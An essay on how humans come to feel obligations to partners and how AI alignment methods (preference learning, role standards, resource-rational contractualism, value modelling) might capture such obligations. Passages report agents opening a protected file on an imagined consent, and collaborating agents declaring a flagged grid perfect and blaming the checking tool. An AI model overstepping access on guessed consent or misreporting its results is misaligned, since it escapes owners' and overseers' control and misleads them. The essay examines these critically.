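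In *Against Cooperation* (2025), Christopher Joseph An doubts that cooperation explains even how people came to follow rules, and argues that explanations in terms of purpose or function don't account for the evolution of rule-following. He might be right, since a hunter may stay at his post out of habit or because he thinks that one must, and the group gets the antelope either way. The benefit of getting meat therefore doesn't by itself explain why humans came to think in terms of rules.

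Tomasello could reply that the two hunters differ once something goes wrong. A hunter who understands the rule can accept a complaint, admit his mistake and work out what to do in an unfamiliar hunt. That might explain why rule-following spread once some people were capable of it, but not how creatures with only habits became capable of it, so an objection like An's still seems to hold. If the ability had some other source, there would be less reason to expect all human standards to be about cooperation, and standards of honour or good workmanship might be just as old.

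Darwall's objection concerns what makes a demand justified, whereas the circularity objection concerned how partners could first come to have standing. In his commentary on Tomasello's article, Darwall argues that an agreement binds two people only because everyone capable of moral action is already required to keep agreements. It also matters that forcing one of them to cooperate would have been wrong. He makes a similar point about equal shares, arguing that two children would still be equals in the sense that matters even if one could do both jobs at the board and the other only one, or if one pulled harder. Darwall concludes that a sense of obligation presupposes an ideal "we", made up of everyone who can hold others to account, and that no actual group can create obligations just by making demands.

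This doesn't refute Tomasello's explanation of the feeling. A psychologist can explain how children learn to count without explaining what numbers are. But Darwall is right that a group's demands aren't justified just because the group makes them. A young man who leaves a criminal gang may feel that he has betrayed his partners, and that feeling may have developed exactly as Tomasello describes, but this doesn't settle whether he has done anything wrong.

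Tomasello replied that his "we" was already ideal, since it includes everyone who would be one of us. But this idealizes who belongs to the group, not the standards they are held to, and even an ideal gang member would be held to the gang's standards. He also said he couldn't see what else a sense of obligation could be a sense of besides the partners' mutual understanding of how people in their position should treat others. Yet he accepts that no explanation of obligation can tell us what we ought to do. If so, partners can share this understanding and both be wrong about how they should treat others.

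Darwall's argument doesn't show that people have the standing to make demands on one another, even if they can't make demands without presupposing that they have it. Street could say that evolution explains why people make this presupposition, just as it explains why they want equal shares.

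## How values of this kind could be learned or specified

Three-year-olds hold their partners to unwritten standards. AI developers can't raise a machine in a family, so they have to give it values another way, most commonly by collecting people's choices.

### Learning from choices

Language models, the AI systems that write text, usually go through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the kind of answers people tend to pick. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

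People don't always pick what they value most, so the scoring has to allow for inconsistency. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the rule that AI researchers use most often. If U(c) is how much a person expects to value option c, the probability that he chooses it is proportional to

exp(β U(c)),

where β measures how consistent he is. At zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing the option he values most.

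Suppose children with the larger share of sweets even things out in 75% of trials after joint work and in 25% after a windfall. I made up these figures, but the pattern resembles Hamann and colleagues' results. A learner with equal numbers of both kinds of trial, and data only on how many sweets each child ended up with, will predict sharing in 50% of trials of either kind. By the rule above, this implies that children value sharing and keeping equally, which is true in neither situation. Adding data on how the children got the sweets corrects the error. If β is 1, sharing then scores about 1.1 more than keeping after joint work and about 1.1 less after a windfall, because the odds are 3 to 1 for sharing in the first case and 3 to 1 against it in the second, and e to the power of 1.1 is roughly 3.

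Researchers can't infer β and the scores separately from the choices. If β were −1, the same data would fit children who dislike sharing after joint work and usually pick the option they dislike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones like this, so researchers have to assume that people mostly choose what they want.

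A language model processes the whole story, including who pulled the board, so it is unlikely to confuse joint work with a windfall. But a learner that correctly predicts 75% may still not have learned that the partner is entitled to complain, or that she can let the lucky child keep his sweets.

### Wanting something and having a claim to it

Developers could try to teach this in the same way, by adding stories in which the partner or a bystander complains or says, "You can keep it." With enough comparisons, the scores might rank all the endings as people do. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who criticize the approach in *Full-Stack Alignment*, concede a similar point, that preferences can technically model norms and social roles. They object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons for it, and that adding the reasons would require an impractically large number of distinct situations.

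What someone wants can also differ from what she has a claim to. Suppose the partner would love another sweet but tells the child to keep it because he shared with her yesterday. He no longer owes it to her, although she wants it as much as before. Or suppose she is too full to want it but hasn't said so. He should still offer it to her, because it's hers to refuse. A system that tracked only her wants would get both cases wrong.

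People who compare endings can teach a system the difference only if someone asks them about it. If they are asked which ending is better, they may choose the one in which the child gives a sweet to a screaming bystander, because the screaming stops. Yet the same people would probably name the partner if they were asked who had a fair complaint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that developers often treat the second kind of answer, a judgement about a particular norm, as if it were the first, a preference that takes everything into account.

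A learner could acquire knowledge about claims by fitting scores to people's choices, as long as the choices are judgements about who owes what. Calling such judgements "preferences" stretches the word a long way. Predicting that someone would waive a claim is also different from that person waiving it. If the system is 95% sure that the partner would let the child keep the sweet, it has good evidence about what the partner would say, but the partner has not yet agreed to it.

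### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should aim to meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They also think everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

A user might want an AI assistant that is arranging a meeting to tell a colleague, falsely, that only Friday is free. If the assistant aims to satisfy the user's preferences, it has a reason to lie, but if it aims to be a good assistant, the standard for that role can forbid lying to the people it writes to, whatever the user wants. This standard resembles Tomasello's role ideals, which apply to anyone who takes on a given role, such as chasing the antelope in a hunt. It also gives the colleague grounds for complaint if the assistant lies, even though nobody trained the assistant on her preferences.

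A user can't swap roles with an AI assistant the way the hunters Tomasello describes could with each other. A new kind of AI system also has no history of partners working out what it should do. Somebody therefore has to set the standard for its behavior. The developer, the user and any colleague the assistant writes to all have a stake in that standard, but the colleague may not know that a machine wrote to her. Even if they all agree, differences in power remain if some of them can walk away more easily than others.

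A role may also be one that nobody should fill. A getaway driver who keeps the engine running performs the role well, but helps with a robbery. Requiring all stakeholders to agree would rule out this role, since the bank would object, but then the moral justification comes from the agreement, and the role is only a way of organising it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim a decisive argument, and describe their paper as a critical review with a research agenda.

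The proposal is compatible with much of the existing training process. Developers could still show people two answers, but ask which one better fits the standard for an assistant.

### Approximating an agreement

If standards should come from agreement, an AI system needs some way to work out what people would agree to when it can't ask them. *Resource-rational contractualism* started as a theory of how people do this. Le Pargneux explains that, in this theory, rules, concern for consequences and imagined bargains are all ways of approximating the result of a real negotiation, and some take more effort than others. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should work this way too.

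In one proposal, an AI system would choose among several methods. Bringing the affected people together to bargain takes the most resources. Simulating the bargain takes fewer, and following a rule that records the result of earlier agreements takes the fewest. In one example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has agreed to it. A system that treated the ban as a stand-in for what neighbours would accept could recognise the party as an exception.

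They define the best arrangement as the one with the largest Nash product. The system should then choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method produces, each Δu is one person's gain from it, and C is the cost of using the method. Simulating a bargain is worthwhile if it is likely to improve the arrangement by more than C.

Subtracting the cost makes the choice of units matter, which it doesn't in the Nash solution alone. If we measured Eve's food in tenths of a unit, every product would be ten times as large, and the same division would still be best. But each product would be larger compared with the cost, so the system might choose a method with a higher cost. To use the formula, the system needs a common scale for people's gains and its own costs. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one possible way to make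 the idea precise.

One experiment tested a simple version of this approach by giving language models four different instructions. The first told the model to apply rules, the second to simulate a negotiation, and the third to decide which of these suited the case before using it. The fourth only asked for a judgement. The main set had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and imagining a bargain led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule.

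All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. Rule-following used little compute but did badly on the hard cases, while simulated negotiation got nearly everything right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose a method fell between the two in compute and accuracy. This choice seemed to help the smallest model most. Even models that gave only a quick judgement were reasonably accurate.

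However, the researchers wrote the cases and used the contractualist solution to decide which answers were correct. An instruction to find the outcome with the greatest mutual benefit therefore told the model what the researchers were looking for. The experiment shows that models can follow such an instruction and that a model can save effort by choosing when to use it, but it doesn't show that opening the file is right.

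The file example also shows why Gilbert's kind of agreement matters. The agent may be right that the owner would consent, but an imagined agreement isn't a joint commitment, and the owner hasn't released anyone from the duty to stay out. People sometimes act on such guesses, as when a neighbour breaks a window to put out a fire, but they expect to explain themselves afterwards. An agent that is good at finding reasons why absent people would agree could break many rules before anyone asked it to explain.

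Evidence about human psychology gives the proposal some support. In *Resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that people reason with more effort when the stakes are higher, which is similar to what Trujillo and colleagues found. The evidence for language models was mixed, though those models are now old. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary, argues that available computing capacity doesn't by itself determine which kind of moral reasoning people use. But a theory that describes people badly can still be a sensible design for a machine, and a machine that judged exactly as people do would copy their mistakes.

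### Who gets a place in the bargain

Suppose two children pull in a board with six sweets while a third child watches. If only the two who pulled are parties to the bargain, the Nash solution gives them three each. If the third child is also a party and nobody gets anything unless all three agree, it gives each child two. If she is a party but the other two can take three each without her, she gets none, because she adds nothing to what they can get.

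We can't determine from the arithmetic which of these is fair. Levine and colleagues include everyone the arrangement affects, which seems to cover a hungry onlooker, but they also measure gains against what people would have without cooperation. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide what the onlooker would have without it.

Babies, animals and future people can't bargain. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory can't easily explain what ordinary people think about animals and future generations, and that its supporters understate how many such judgements there are. Designers could give an animal a simulated representative, much like Scanlon's trustee.

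The starting point also reflects existing differences in power, as it did for Adam and Eve. Suppose a large shop and a small one would save £100 by sharing a delivery van, but the large shop could save £60 by sharing with another partner. The Nash solution gives the large shop £80 and the small shop £20. That may be fair if the large shop found the other partner through its own efforts, but it seems less fair if the large shop had already bought up the small shop's other possible partners. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, but it isn't clear whether this covers how someone got a good alternative.

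Adults in Le Pargneux and Cushman's scenarios favoured the person with more bargaining power, so a system that copied them might do the same. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. If that means ignoring what each side could get elsewhere, the shops might receive £50 each. An AI system could recommend this split as fair, but the large shop would have no self-interested reason to accept it, because it would do better by leaving. Levine and colleagues also allow for other ideals, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and say that much of their framework would still apply.

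### Writing values down

Developers increasingly write down the values they want in ordinary language. A company may write a "constitution", a list of principles, then have a language model use it to criticise and revise its own answers, and train the model on the revisions. Edelman and colleagues think such text has too little structure. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. A capable model may well choose sensibly, but its developers can't tell from the text alone how it will interpret the next case.

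One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which define what kind of thing a value or norm is without specifying which ones people should have. In one such model, by Klingefjord and colleagues, a person's values are what she pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. They had a language model interview people about questions such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a position such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible," but on reflection cared about whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

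This is good evidence that people will accept such a procedure, but the procedure suits personal ideals better than obligations between partners. A system could learn that the lucky child pays attention to kindness without learning whose permission he needs to keep the sweet.

To represent obligations of this kind, a model would need to record who owes what to whom, how the obligation arose and who can cancel it. Suppose two children pull a board together to get sweets, and one gets more than the other. The record would show that the lucky child owes his partner one sweet because they pulled the board together, and that only she can release him. The model would delete the obligation if she told him to keep the sweet, but not if a passer-by did. It could apply the same structure to a promise or a borrowed bicycle without thousands of new training comparisons.

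Such a record is easy to inspect but hard to fill in, because partners rarely state their terms and people in different societies may disagree about whether the child owes anything. A fixed list could also miss the sort of obligation that Clark and colleagues described, in which friends keep track of each other's needs rather than what they owe each other. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

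### Watching, protesting and taking part

A machine could try to fill in the record by watching people. One method Edelman and colleagues describe looks for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. In the invented figures above, the extra sharing after joint work might come from a norm or from fondness for a partner, and the learner can't tell which from the sharing alone.

Protests would help a learner tell whether a norm requires equal shares or children merely like them. Suppose partners object to 60% of unequal divisions in the first case and 20% in the second. A learner that initially thought the two equally likely should think a norm three times as likely as a mere preference after one complaint, and nine times as likely after two independent complaints. It could also learn something about who has standing to complain by noting who does.

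Complaints can mislead too. A bully complains when his victims keep their sweets, and they give in. A norm that everybody follows may produce no complaints, so a learner that relied on complaints would overlook the norms people take most seriously. The accused person's response is better evidence. Someone who apologises when he has nothing to fear probably accepts the complaint, and an excuse shows what he thinks counts as a good reason.

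Children get this evidence both when they complain to others and when others complain to them. Kachel and colleagues found that children also teach partners who don't know how to play. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) argue that infants learn actively from the start, relying on goal-driven actions suited to a social world, and that computational theories of development have to account for this. Gweon (2023) wants machines that learn from people and help to teach them, taking their values, intentions and beliefs into account, rather than only predicting what they will do.

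Reinforcement learning from human feedback is somewhat like protest, since a low score discourages an answer. But when a child protests, she can tell her partner what he did wrong, and he can reply that he didn't see she had only one sweet. A language model's low score usually comes from a rater the model hasn't wronged, and the model can't dispute the score.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of grievances, excuses and apologies. They may learn from other people's quarrels much of what children learn from their own. First-hand experience may therefore matter more for caring about what partners owe each other than for knowing it.

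Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tried to build a motive of this general kind into simulated agents. They put two agents on a circular track, where each could sense when it crossed the other agent, the other's "shadow" or a fixed object. Crossing a shadow gave the same signal as crossing the agent itself, but the other agent sensed nothing. The agents came to prefer each other's company when they were rewarded for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing the other and being influenced in return, but not when they were given curiosity, modelled as a reward for surprising events. The imitation and influence rewards also helped the agents cooperate on tasks where only one of them received a reward for what the other did.

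Fernando and colleagues took the idea partly from Tomasello's claim that people share intentions for the sake of it. Their agents had something like an interest in a partner, but nothing in the rewards would make one agent think that the other owed it a reply. The experiment supports the narrower point that wanting to predict others doesn't automatically lead to wanting to interact with them.

Tomasello's *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that more examples will be enough. If learning alone explained development, he argues, children could learn anything at any age, and they can't. What they learn depends on abilities for making decisions and sharing agency that mature over the first years of life. A machine needn't mature in the same order, but on his view its designers should consider what kind of agent is learning as well as what it learns from.

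### Whether a machine could be a partner

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could benefit from studying how biological agents evolved. Species on the line leading to humans used a series of increasingly complex architectures for agency, and humans then formed shared agencies that they coordinated through language. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) describes the basic kind of agent as a feedback control system, which pursues a goal, decides how to reach it in the current situation and monitors whether its action is working.

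Language models developed in a different order from humans. They learned to produce language before developers gave them goals and tools. This doesn't prove they can't share agency, but we can't assume that a machine saying "Let's do it together" has the abilities that came before language in human evolution, as we usually can with a person.

A language model can write, "I'll check the figures if you draft the text," but it isn't obvious that this expresses the readiness Gilbert requires. If readiness is only a disposition to do one's part and not drop out without the other's agreement, we could test for it by giving the model a tempting alternative, as psychologists do with children. If the words have to express something the model wants or intends in a fuller sense, good behaviour wouldn't be enough to show readiness.

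Gilbert's rule that the parties must cancel a joint commitment together raises a more practical problem. The company that runs the model can change or withdraw it without asking the model or the user. A human partner may also die or lose his memory, but no third party is entitled to cancel his commitments. A company could agree not to interfere, though the user would then have a commitment from the company as well as from the model.

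Darwall's conditions require more. A model can describe another person's position and judge plausibly whether a complaint is warranted, but it is much less clear that it can feel blame or hold itself to a demand. *Generative models of living development* distinguishes systems that coordinate sensing and action, systems with a more lifelike organisation that includes norms and a history of their own, and agents with a first-person perspective. It argues that synthetic systems can show the first two kinds of organisation, but that behaviour alone can't establish a first-person perspective. Anyone who thinks blame must be felt will therefore not accept a machine's apologies, however appropriate, as proof that it feels blame.

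*Instrumental Robots* disputes Nyholm's claim that a machine working under human supervision collaborates with its supervisor. Acting together requires a shared intention to do so, and the paper denies that people and AI systems share one. A machine might meet Bratman's conditions for shared intention more easily than Gilbert's, but meeting them wouldn't by itself give it obligations to anyone.

We can test how well machines collaborate without deciding whether they have intentions. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of agents built on GPT-4o, an older language model, four kinds of puzzle in which the partners had different information or different tools. In one, an agent could see the target row of abstract shapes but not move them, while its partner could place shapes but not see the target. The pairs solved 60.5% of all 400 puzzles, but only 34% of those with abstract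 shapes. People have scored 78% to 96% on similar tasks, but the studies differ, so the comparison is rough.

Many failures concerned common ground. In one case, a checking tool flagged a remaining mistake in a grid, but both agents declared the grid perfect and blamed the tool. Agents also repeated answers that had already failed. Such failures to use feedback appeared in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. When Hernandez and Wilson added instructions to question assumptions, take in feedback and confirm shared understanding, pairs solved 70.5% of 200 new puzzles. Newer models may do much better without these instructions.

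Agents sometimes gave in when their partner disagreed, even when they had been right, and this is the observation most relevant to obligation. A partner who accepts every complaint isn't judging whether it is justified, so he can't accept it as legitimate in Tomasello's sense. He also can't hold anyone else to a standard. But the puzzles never gave either agent a reason to desert the other or keep a larger share, so they tested coordination but barely tested commitment.

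People may not treat machines as partners. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. In an experiment they describe, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), people repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a computer program and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. The programs were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a program. But Yasseri and colleagues also report long-standing evidence that people are polite to computers and return their favours, even when they know they are dealing with a computer. They caution that this behaviour is no reason to assume the machine has moral commitments of its own.

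### Keeping commitments between people

Even if machines can't be parties to commitments, they can help people keep the ones they make to each other. *Interrogating artificial agency* discusses the view that machines act autonomously "but on behalf of humans, organisations and institutions". It points out that a machine can still act even if its agency depends on human agency in this way. A shop's AI agent could agree on a delivery date with a customer, and the customer would then have a claim against the shop.

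Gilbert's theory can accommodate this, since the shop could authorise its agent to make decisions on its behalf, within limits the customer knows about. If the parcel didn't arrive, the customer could demand an explanation from people who can give one and can pay for the loss. This is the strongest reason for keeping machines as instruments, because a company that treated its agent as the partner could apologise on the agent's behalf, replace it and claim to owe nothing.

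But a tool usually serves its owner. Suppose two flatmates use an AI system to divide the housework, and the one who pays for it tells it to drop his turn at the washing-up. If it obeys, it helps him break his commitment. To uphold the arrangement, it would have to ask the other flatmate first, because only she can release him from it.
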